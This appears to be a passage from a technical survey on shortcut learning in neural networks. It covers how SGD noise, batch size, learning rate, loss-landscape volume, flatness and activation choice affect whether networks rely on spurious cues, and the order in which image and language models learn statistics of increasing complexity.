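The two-coordinate example shows what each part does. Let A = 1, use the exponential loss, and write u and v for the contributions of the rule and the cue, as before. For a given u, the full-batch penalty is smallest at v = ½ ln((1 − q)/q), which is also where the loss itself is smallest. It therefore gives the model no reason to drop the cue. The variance between batches comes from differences in their share of conflicting examples. For batches much smaller than the dataset, it adds the penalty

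(ηq(1 − q)/b)·e^(−2u)·(sinh²v + B²cosh²v).

This is smallest at v = 0 and falls as u grows, so it pushes the model away from the cue and towards the rule.

The penalty's effect can be weak. With q = 0.05, a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 8, u = 0.5 and v = 1, the penalty is about 0.08% of the loss for a cue of strength B = 2 and about 1.8% for B = 10. The penalty also shrinks faster than the loss as u grows, so it matters most before the model has fitted the data well.

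*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to prove that, in linear models, SGD suppresses reliance on the cue, while full-batch gradient descent does not and may increase it. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, the full-batch result applies when q is below one third, the cue is strong enough and the dataset is large enough. The harm then grows in proportion to the learning rate. With small batches or a strong cue, the variance penalty outweighs this harm.

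The argument depends on reusing a fixed set of batches. If every step draws fresh examples, successive batches are independent, and the same expansion gives only the full-batch penalty at this order. This is consistent with *Beyond Implicit Bias*, which found that small batches gave no implicit-bias advantage in training on image and language data without repeated examples. This mechanism may therefore have little effect in the fresh-data setting of LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem.

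### Small batches and large learning rates in deep networks

Mirzaie and colleagues tested the prediction at q = 0.05 on several datasets, including Domino, a stacked-image dataset like MNIST-CIFAR. For each batch size they tried six learning rates and kept the highest worst-group accuracy. Paper Notes lists the following results, in per cent.

| Batch size | Colored MNIST | Domino | Waterbirds | CelebA |
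|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 79.7 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 56.3 | 77.7 | 51.9 |
| 64 | 67.5 | 51.9 | 67.9 | 40.5 |
| 256 | 64.7 | 43.4 | 68.2 | 45.0 |

Smaller batches clearly did better on Domino and Waterbirds, but on CelebA a batch size of 8 was only one point better than 256. On CivilComments, with a fixed learning rate, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.7% at a batch size of 8 to 53.7% at 128, while average accuracy rose slightly. On MultiNLI, results varied by only 1.6 points across all batch sizes.

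These comparisons may not isolate the effect of gradient noise. For the same number of passes through the data, training with a batch size of 8 takes 32 times as many steps as training with a batch size of 256, which could give the network more time to learn the rule. Mirzaie and colleagues provide better evidence for the mechanism. On all five datasets where they estimated the implicit penalty, networks with a smaller estimated penalty had higher worst-group accuracy. *The Silent Helper* also reports that stronger implicit regularisation improves worst-group accuracy, and that better overall generalisation does not fully explain the gain.

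Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They trained networks ranging from small fully connected ones to a WideResNet101, on data that included parities, coloured digits, stacked images, Waterbirds and CelebA. Higher learning rates generally gave higher accuracy on test data in which the spurious cue did not help predict the label. In images of two digits side by side, where the brighter digit was the cue, the pixels of the dimmer, structured digit influenced predictions more at high learning rates.

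They attribute the effect to confident mistakes on examples that conflict with the cue. Large steps can make a network very confident in the cue early in training, and the conflicting examples then dominate the updates when the loss is cross-entropy.

Barsbey and colleagues agree with Mirzaie and colleagues that larger steps help in minibatch training, but they attribute the benefit to confident mistakes rather than gradient variance. Gradient variance requires minibatches, whereas confident mistakes could also occur in full-batch training. Mirzaie and colleagues found that full-batch descent does not benefit from larger steps, which favours the variance explanation, at least for steps small enough for their approximation to hold. Their finding is weaker evidence about the large steps in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments. Neither explanation helps when q = 0.

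### The evolutionary-game model

A different argument also favours minibatches over full batches. Li and colleagues model each training example as a player that chooses between two strategies. With one, the example's gradient mainly trains a part of the network that detects the rule, and with the other, it mainly trains a separate part that detects the cue. The payoff is the reduction in that example's own loss. More examples adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and each example also has a small probability ε of switching at random.

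With full-batch training, an example's payoff depends on how many examples in the whole dataset follow each strategy. If training has already strengthened the part of the network that uses the cue, a few examples that follow the rule have a low payoff because the average update works against them. Li and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, all examples eventually follow the cue as ε approaches zero.

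With minibatches, examples that follow the rule sometimes land in the same batch by chance. The update from that batch then gives them a higher payoff than the examples that follow the cue. If the payoff is higher when all examples follow the rule than when all follow the cue, all examples eventually follow the rule. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

Li and colleagues assume that the two parts of the network share no neurons and that examples change strategy according to payoff. They don't derive either assumption from gradient descent, so the link to real training is weak. They have some evidence for the first assumption from a network with 32 units in its last hidden layer. When they retrained the output layer with a penalty that favours few connections, the layer used three units to read the digit and a different one to read the colour.

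In the Colored MNIST experiment with q = 0.1, batch size had an effect in the direction the theorem predicts, but a weaker one. Both networks fitted all the training images. On new images from the same distribution, full-batch training reached 97.10% accuracy and batches of 128 reached 98.06%. Even if all the full-batch errors were on the 10% of images whose colour conflicts with the digit, the network classified 71% of those images correctly. It therefore mostly followed the digit, whereas the theorem predicts that full-batch training would settle on the colour cue.

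The theorem also conflicts with the two-coordinate linear model. In that model, whenever q is above zero, errors on conflicting examples eventually move full-batch gradient flow away from the cue. In the game, the examples that follow the cue come to dominate the updates. The results therefore concern different dynamics, and only the linear model's are derived directly from the loss.

### How quickly training forgets its starting weights

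The analysis of saddle-to-saddle dynamics showed that the scale of the starting weights affects whether a network learns in stages. Das and colleagues examined how long the effect of this scale lasts in ordinary image networks. In the setting described at the start, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, test accuracy varied across starting scales by 26.5 percentage points with SGD, but by only 4.3 with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Weight decay cannot explain this difference, because the Adam runs had none.

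Training longer did not help SGD. After 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, the spread was almost unchanged. Das and colleagues propose that the relevant quantity is the accumulated strength of the implicit penalty, which they estimate for SGD as

(1/b) Σηₖ²,

summed over training steps. This is the strength η/b from the modified loss, multiplied by η for each step and added up. For a fixed number of passes, the number of steps is proportional to 1/b, so the total is proportional to η²/b². Their measurements follow this quantity closely.

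| Starting learning rate | Batch size | Relative total | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

Training for 5,000 passes multiplies the total by only about 17, too little to make much difference on this scale. An explicit penalty works faster. At a learning rate of 0.01, an L2 penalty of strength 0.01 reduced the spread to 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

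For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, Das and colleagues use the sum of the learning rates, without squaring them or dividing by the batch size. The theory of spectral descent may explain why Muon is less sensitive to the scale of the starting weights. Under spectral flow, unlike gradient flow, the learning time does not depend on how small those weights are.

These results show that a claim about hitting times needs the most detail about the starting weights when training uses slow, large-batch SGD without a penalty. This kind of training is also the closest to gradient flow, the setting of most of the proofs. The following table compares the main experiments.

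| Change made | Effect on learning order | Effect on the final network | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD to Adam, designed shortcuts and standard benchmarks | Not established | Less reliance on the cue | None in the theorems; tuned on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments |
| SGD to Muon, digits with a pixel cue | Uses the pixel earlier; SGD uses the digit first | More reliance on a dim pixel, less on a bright one | 0.1 for Muon |
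| SGD to Muon, cyclic sequences | No designed cue | Fails on the advance missing from training | None; adding it did not help |
| Large to small batches | Not established | Higher worst-group accuracy, by an amount that varies between datasets | None in the theorems |
| Low to high learning rate | Not established | Less reliance on the cue | None in the stated update rule |
| Full batch to batches of 128, Colored MNIST | Not established | Test accuracy rises from 97.10% to 98.06% | None in the stated loss |
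| Small to large starting weights, SGD | No designed cue; fits the training labels later | Test accuracy falls from 85.0% to 58.6% | None |
| Same change of starting weights, Adam | No designed cue; time to fit the labels barely changes | Test accuracy varies by 4.3 points | None |

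## Experiments that separate the loss landscape from the training path

Changing the optimiser can change which solution a network reaches, but a network may be biased towards simple functions before any optimiser runs. If simple functions fill most of the weight space, almost any search for weights that fit the data would end at a simple function. Neither simple solutions nor shortcuts would then be specific to gradient descent.

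Researchers call this idea the *volume hypothesis*. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines it as the claim that, among weights with zero training error, those that generalise well take up a large volume. The volume of a set of weights is the probability that a random draw from some fixed distribution lands in it. Let P(f) be the probability that weights drawn this way compute the function f. If f and g both fit the training data, P(f)/P(g) is how many times more likely a random network that fits the data is to compute f than g.

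In the two-coordinate linear model, suppose the shortcut is perfect, A = 1, B = 2, and both weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. About 70% of the weight settings that fit the data follow the cue, and the other 30% follow the rule. Gradient flow from zero weights follows the cue every time, so gradient training has the same bias as random sampling here, but a stronger one.

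### Simplicity before training

For functions of a few bits, researchers can estimate P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, by drawing many sets of weights and counting how often each function appears. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* and found that P(f) is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is the compressed size of the function's table of outputs and a and b are constants.

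In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this preference matters by weakening it. They used Boolean functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions. They drew 100 million sets of random weights for a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the sampled functions were spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. This is because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions but halves the probability of each one.

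At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that most draws gave complex ones.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks from both kinds of starting weights on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference for simple functions generalised much worse. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the other networks typically learned simpler ones. SGD therefore did not make up for the weaker preference.

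This experiment doesn't fully separate volume from the training path, because larger starting weights also change how training proceeds. A more direct test is to use volumes alone to predict what SGD learns. Mingard and colleagues found that such predictions matched the main trends. They also cite *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, a 2021 comparison which found that SGD and random sampling reach functions with roughly the same probabilities on many datasets. Pakman and colleagues object that the 2021 paper's argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that practical networks do not meet.

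Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks in *Neural Redshift*. As Pakman and colleagues summarise it, most of the weight space of a given architecture corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. A bias towards simple functions therefore exists before the first gradient step. It favours a particular shortcut only if the cue is simpler than the rule by the same measure.

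### Fitting data without gradients

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) replaced gradient descent with methods that use no gradients. *Guess and check* draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly, while *pattern search* tries changes to the weights. With small training sets, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

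Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights in Chiang and colleagues' experiment had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, using 16 handwritten digits, all 0s or 7s. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve. SGD had no weight decay in these runs.

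Here the difference must come from the training path. Rescaling a layer of this ReLU network changes the size of the output but not the predicted class, so the same share of random networks fits the data at every scale. But large starting weights produce large outputs, so with cross-entropy loss, learning almost stops soon after the network fits the training images.

Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network helped SGD but not random sampling. Extra depth harmed both by similar amounts, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture.

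The main objection to all these tests is that they are small. A random function has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching 16 two-class labels, and a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching 32. Peleg and Hein therefore stopped at 32 training examples. Direct sampling is infeasible for a trained language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, put the chance of drawing weights that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

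Pakman and colleagues estimated volumes indirectly, which let them use larger training sets. Their algorithm moves through the weight space and continually updates its estimate of the volume at each combination of training and test accuracy. It avoids combinations with large estimated volumes and refines the estimates until it visits all combinations about equally often. They applied it to networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The test accuracies for their smallest network, in per cent, were as follows.

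| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the dataset grows. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but any gap must as both accuracies approach 100%. On the digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient-trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that volume becomes the main factor with more data is therefore mixed.

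*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found stronger support for the volume hypothesis by estimating volumes for networks with up to about a million parameters. At low training loss, the most common networks generalised at least as well as those trained with SGD, although this advantage was smaller in wide networks.

### What volume alone would favour

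Two theoretical results show how much the answer depends on the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. It proves that, for linear and some non-linear activations, guess and check gets worse as width increases, until it is no better than ignoring the training data. For linear networks with suitably normalised weights, guess and check gets better as depth increases, until it is perfect. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent generalised well in both cases.

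Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that random ReLU networks can generalise if a small network explains the data. Suppose a network of width w and depth d computes the labels, and a larger network of width W and depth D is drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples. With high probability, the larger network's error on new examples is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of inputs and outputs. Many different settings of its extra weights let it compute the small network's function, so that function occupies a large volume of parameter space.

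The theorem measures error on data like the training set. If q is zero, the shortcut and the rule make the same predictions on such data, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. If q is above zero, a network with an error well below q must follow the rule on most of the examples where the two conflict. Once n is much larger than wdWD/q, where w and d describe a network that computes the rule, nearly all the volume therefore belongs to networks that have learned the rule, even if the shortcut is much simpler.

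### Changing the activation function

The choice of activation function affects how strongly a network prefers simple functions. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, designed activations for particular tasks. They defined each activation by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a new network with the activation fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the activation to improve performance on validation data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

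Learned activations were hardly better than ReLU for classifying small images, and those that started as ReLU became smoother versions of it. When the network had to predict the class as a number, learned activations improved accuracy and the network learned more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, they closed the performance gap between neural networks and decision trees. Other learned activations eliminated grokking. On data with shortcuts, different activations made networks learn different image features.

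These results show that gradient training is not inevitably biased towards simple solutions, since the same kind of training can learn more complex functions with a different activation. But changing the activation changes the gradients as well as the volumes, so the results do not establish that volume causes the bias.

### Flatness around shortcut solutions

Researchers have also studied the region around individual solutions. A solution is *flat* if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and *sharp* if they raise it a lot. Flatness is related to volume because a region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume.

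In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each always gave the right label. They then tested the networks on images where these features disagreed. Networks of three architectures all relied most on colour. A ResNet20 trained with Adam's default settings, which include no weight decay, also used scale, shape and orientation, to decreasing degrees.

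Scimeca and colleagues trained separate networks to use each feature, using images in which only that feature predicted the label. The loss was flatter around the colour solution than around the orientation solution. They also added random changes to each network's weights and retrained it on the original data, where all the features agreed with the label. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large changes, while the others gradually switched to colour. From most to least robust, the features were colour, shape, scale and orientation, which differs slightly from the order of preference.

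They estimated the complexity of each feature by the size of the smallest ResNet20 variant that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600, and orientation more than 273,000. This ranking matches the order of preference. But the estimate depends on gradient training succeeding, so it measures how hard a feature is to learn as well as how many weights are needed to represent it.

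In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) ran similar tests on the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. In one task, the models had to search a passage for the answer to a question. Every training example allowed three shortcuts: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most similar to the question, or choosing the only name of the right type. Both models preferred the first-sentence shortcut.

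In the other task, the models chose among four answers. They could choose the answer containing a single word that often appeared in correct answers, or the one that shared the most words with the passage and question. By the end of training, both models relied more on the single word. In both tasks, the preferred shortcut had a flatter and deeper region of low loss around it.

Shinoda and colleagues also measured a description length for each shortcut, much as Marty and colleagues did, but they counted all the bits needed to encode the labels, not just the excess over the final loss. The results, in thousands of bits, were as follows.

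| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Similar sentence | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | First sentence | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| NaturalQuestions | Similar sentence | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| NaturalQuestions | Answer type | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Single word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Shared words | 4.16 | 3.55 |
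| ReClor | Single word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Shared words | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The preferred shortcut has the shortest description in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD, where the similar-sentence shortcut has a shorter one. When a shortcut was easier to learn, the models needed a smaller share of conflicting examples to do equally well with and without it, so a shortcut that is easy to learn is not necessarily hard to remove.

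A flat solution need not generalise well. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on small and large parts of the same dataset. When measured on the small part, all the networks had low loss, and those trained on more data were in much smaller regions of low loss but generalised far better.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic problem in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. If we multiply the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number α and divide the next layer's weights by α, the network computes the same function, but the flatness of the loss can change by an arbitrary amount.

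Curvature alone cannot explain how well a network generalises or whether it uses a shortcut, because weights that compute the same function can have different curvature. For example, in the one-unit linear network f = vux, if the label y equals x and x has variance 1, every pair of weights with uv = 1 fits perfectly. Under the loss ½(y − f)², the largest curvature at such a point is u² + v², which is 2 at u = v = 1 but about 100 at u = 10 and v = 0.1.

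Ordinary volume has a related problem, because the weights with uv close to 1 form a strip of infinite area. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by measuring probability under the distribution of starting weights. Fan and colleagues scale each random change to the size of the weights it affects, which reduces the problem for comparisons of flatness.

The objection is weaker against claims about training. Rescaling affects gradient descent because it takes its steps in the original weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the point with curvature 2 but not at the one with curvature 100, where each step would overshoot by more than the last.

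### Why the end of training does not determine the order

Volume and flatness describe regions where training could end, but the hitting times S and R depend on what the network learns along the way and which saddles it passes.

In the two-coordinate model with q = 0.05, the loss landscape and the training path can favour opposite solutions. A weight setting classifies every training example correctly only if the rule's contribution is positive and larger in magnitude than the cue's. All such settings follow the rule, so the shortcut occupies none of their volume. Yet with A = 1 and B = 2, gradient flow on squared loss follows the shortcut until t ≈ 2.9.

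In Shinoda and colleagues' multiple-choice task, the models first relied more on shared words, and only later on the single informative word, although the single-word solution was flatter and had a shorter description. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pretrained models can already recognise shared words through attention, but need hundreds of steps to find the informative word. Both solutions are shortcuts, so this does not compare S with R, but it shows that flatness can predict which solution models end up preferring and still wrongly predict which they learn first.

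Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues found something similar with a perfect shortcut in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022). Their networks had to tell odd digits from even ones, and every even digit in the training set had a white patch in one corner. The loss was unusually flat around the solution that used the patch. During training, they used the theory of infinitely wide networks to estimate how much information the network's representation kept about the input. This estimate rose at first and then fell sharply. After it began to fall, the loss on digits without patches began to rise. They interpret this as the network making progress on the digits before switching to the patch. The estimate is only an upper bound and applies to infinitely wide networks, so the timing in ordinary networks could differ.

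Connecting volume with order requires knowing which starting weights lead to which solutions, and by what path. Scherlis and Belrose propose that training reaches a region of low loss with a probability proportional to the volume of starting weights around it. If true, this would help predict the final solution. Predicting the order requires the probability of starting from weights that bring training close to the shortcut before it comes close to the rule. This is the probability that S < R, so nobody can calculate it without analysing training itself.

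Another possible link is that training samples networks in proportion to volume at every level of training error, not only at the end. In the two-coordinate example with q = 0.05, the cue takes up about 70% of the volume among weights with at most 5% error, and none of it at zero error. A method that sampled this way while gradually lowering the permitted error would usually find the shortcut first and then the rule.

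The evidence on whether real training behaves like this is mixed. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume around a language model shrinks during training, which fits the idea that training moves from common functions to rarer ones. Fan and colleagues saw the same trend in grokking on modular arithmetic, where networks trained with weight decay moved steadily from flat to sharp solutions. But *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports that networks that generalise have more volume in total, and that gradient training gets trapped in solutions that do not generalise because it lowers the loss too quickly. The two findings about volume are compatible if the solutions that generalise are each small but very numerous. If training gets trapped in this way, however, it is not sampling solutions by volume at each level of loss, and volume cannot determine the order in which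 a network learns.

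## Learning order observed on natural images and in language models

Ordinary photographs and text have no cue and rule chosen in advance, so the hitting times S and R have no fixed targets. Researchers studying learning order there must instead compare the network with a simpler predictor or a simpler version of the data, and the result depends partly on which one they choose.

### Linear classifiers and early image networks

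Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. They used mutual information, I(F; Y), which is the number of bits that the network's prediction F gives about the label Y. If L is the linear classifier's prediction, I(F; Y | L) is what F adds for someone who already knows L. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is then

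μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

The ratio of μ to I(F; Y) is 1 if the network adds nothing to the linear classifier. It is above zero even for unrelated classifiers, for example about 0.24 for two that are each right 75% of the time and make errors independently. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore also calculated the ratio for a random classifier as accurate as the linear one.

In one task, a convolutional network classified CIFAR-10 images as belonging to the first five classes or the last five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the ratio was 0.80, compared with 0.31 for the random classifier. The network then kept improving while μ stayed about level, so it retained what it shared with the linear classifier. These runs used plain SGD without weight decay or other regularisation, so of the image studies, this one is the most relevant to unpenalised training.

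The choice of linear classifier weakens the result for this task. Several linear classifiers did equally well, and the researchers picked the one that best fitted the network at the end of the early phase, a selection that favours a high ratio. A linear classifier is also not necessarily a shortcut, since it may use some of the same features as the intended rule.

Nakkiran and colleagues then compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. As training progressed, the smaller networks accounted for the 18-layer network's performance in that order, but the stages for four and six layers were less distinct.

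### Means and covariances before finer structure

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) measured simplicity by the statistics of the images. The simplest are the average image of each class and the covariance, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

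The researchers made three synthetic versions of CIFAR-10. The crudest drew each class from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of that class's real images, and the other two came from image generators of increasing quality. They trained a ResNet18 from the same starting weights on each version and on the real images, then tested every trained network on real images.

The network trained on the crudest copy was as accurate as the one trained on real images for about 50 steps, or about an eighth of a full pass through the training images. The networks trained on the two generated copies were as accurate for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Finer structure in the photographs therefore did not improve accuracy at first, though equally accurate networks may still make different predictions.

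This kind of simplicity concerns which statistics of the data the model uses, and it can change while the function stays equally simple. Refinetti and colleagues analysed a single unit whose decision boundary is always a straight line. During training, the direction of the line depends first on the class means, then on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

The ResNet18 runs used momentum, a changing learning rate and a weight decay of 0.0005. At these settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 0.1% in the first 50 steps and 5% in the first 2,000, so it is unlikely to explain the learning order early in training. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet showed the same order, so the order does not require small random starting weights.

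Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed this design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They changed the pixels of images from one class as little as possible to make their mean and covariance match those of another class. These images are much like ones in which a cue and a rule conflict.

After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they now had, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, the networks became less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy on the edited images often fell below chance. Most of these runs used AdamW and gradually increased the learning rate at the start. Belrose and colleagues found the same general pattern in another network trained by SGD with momentum and no such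 increase.

### Low frequencies in texture tasks

An image can also be written as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where fine texture matters more than shape, including classifying tissue scans, fabrics and ground surfaces. They call low frequencies a shortcut if a network relies on them heavily and removing them from both training and test images improves accuracy on ordinary test data.

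A ResNet-50 trained from scratch met both conditions on these tasks. When the researchers removed only the lowest frequency component from the test images, accuracy fell by 28% on ground surfaces and 24% on scans of colorectal tissue. When they removed several low frequencies and trained a new network, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images (from 84% to 88% on the tissue scans) and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, accuracy on ordinary images rose by only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3%.

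Şirin and colleagues conclude that the networks overlook high frequencies that are more predictive. This is plausible, but they also renormalised the images after removing the low frequencies, which amplifies the remaining ones. Some of the gain could come from the fine texture becoming more available, as when Hermann and colleagues amplified one feature.

Their definition also excludes some features that could be shortcuts in the sense used here. On galaxy and satellite images, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 1% but raised it on corrupted images by 3–7%. In these tasks, low frequencies may be a useful cue that fails when conditions change.

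The experiments tested only trained networks, so they do not show when the networks began to rely on low frequencies. The main runs used weight decay, though the researchers report similar conclusions with other optimisers and settings. Spectral bias does not establish the learning order either, because it concerns the frequencies of the learned function, not those of the image.

### Word frequencies before longer sequences

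A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The simplest comparison is an *n-gram* model, which uses counts from a body of text to estimate the probability of a word given the n − 1 words before it. With n = 1 (a *unigram*), the estimate is the word's overall frequency. With n = 2 (a *bigram*), it also depends on the previous word.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen compared 1,418 saved versions of language models with n-grams. The models included transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers recorded the probability each saved version gave to each of about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training data.

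The models' predictions first correlated most strongly with word frequency, then with bigrams, and then with longer n-grams, up to n = 5. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models. Word frequency, 5-gram probability, and how similar a word's meaning was to its context together explained 86–98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities when word frequency had its greatest influence.

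Models of three architectures showed the same learning order, so the order probably comes more from the text and the prediction task than from any one architecture. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million weights.

Correlations with different n-grams overlap, which makes the order harder to measure. The bigram probability satisfies

log p(word | previous word) = log p(word) + PMI,

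where PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the adjustment for the previous word. A model that knows only word frequencies therefore already correlates with bigram probabilities. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) separates the two terms. In the two models it studies, probes could read word frequency from the internal representations much more accurately than PMI.

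Michaelov and colleagues reduced the overlap by including word frequency and 5-gram probability in the same regression. While the weight on word frequency was rising, the weight on 5-gram probability fell slightly. This is better evidence of a learning order than the correlations alone.

Belrose and colleagues generated text from unigram and bigram models and measured the loss of Pythia models on it throughout training. The loss was lowest between roughly 64 and 256 steps, and it reached its minimum earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000 as the models learned more about real text. Later it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the artificial text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

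Different random seeds barely changed these curves, and a longer learning-rate warmup did not consistently change their shape. Developers usually train language models with a version of Adam, weight decay and a learning-rate schedule, so their checkpoints are indirect evidence about training without a penalty. However, the first minima come early, before weight decay has had much time to act.

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested models on grammatical constructions such as the "not to mention" in its title. Pythia-12b and two other models learned the correct form before the meaning, which they grasped gradually. This is not a case of a shortcut coming before a rule, because form and meaning are not competing ways to get the same answer.

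### Counting before copying from context

Small transformers allow a more exact test, because researchers can write down the competing strategies. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. Each sequence had its own random transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

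Suppose there are two tokens, A and B. The next token is A 90% of the time after an A and 40% of the time after a B, so A makes up 80% of a long sequence. The average losses for the three strategies are as follows.

| Strategy | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Guess evenly | 1.00 bits |
| Count how common each token is | 0.72 bits |
| Count what followed earlier copies of the current token | 0.57 bits |

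Counting single tokens therefore gives nearly two thirds of the possible improvement, while ignoring their order.

The transformers went through the three strategies in this order, and moved rapidly from the second to the third. They implemented the third with an *induction head*, a circuit that finds earlier copies of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed them. Edelman and colleagues measured how far the model's output was from each strategy throughout training. This is very close to measuring hitting times, with single-token counting as the shortcut and the induction head as the structured solution.

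The researchers then changed the training sequences so that counting single tokens no longer helped. In the two-token example, this would happen if each token followed itself 90% of the time, because A and B would then be equally common. The transformers learned the correct strategy faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The simpler strategy had therefore probably delayed learning of the correct one.

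### When an early statistic helps

A statistic that a model learns early can also be a useful step, like the easy terms of a staircase function. Word frequency may have this role in language models. Because it is one of the two terms in the bigram formula, it remains part of the correct answer after the model learns the other term, and by that standard it belongs to the structured solution.

It can still cause errors if the model gives it too much weight. Michaelov and colleagues found that, even late in training, models gave frequent words higher probabilities than the 5-gram probabilities justified. They also cite evidence that attention heads which apply n-gram statistics from the context appear only after a model has learned n-grams from its training data. This order is consistent with the learned n-grams helping the heads to form, but does not prove that they do.

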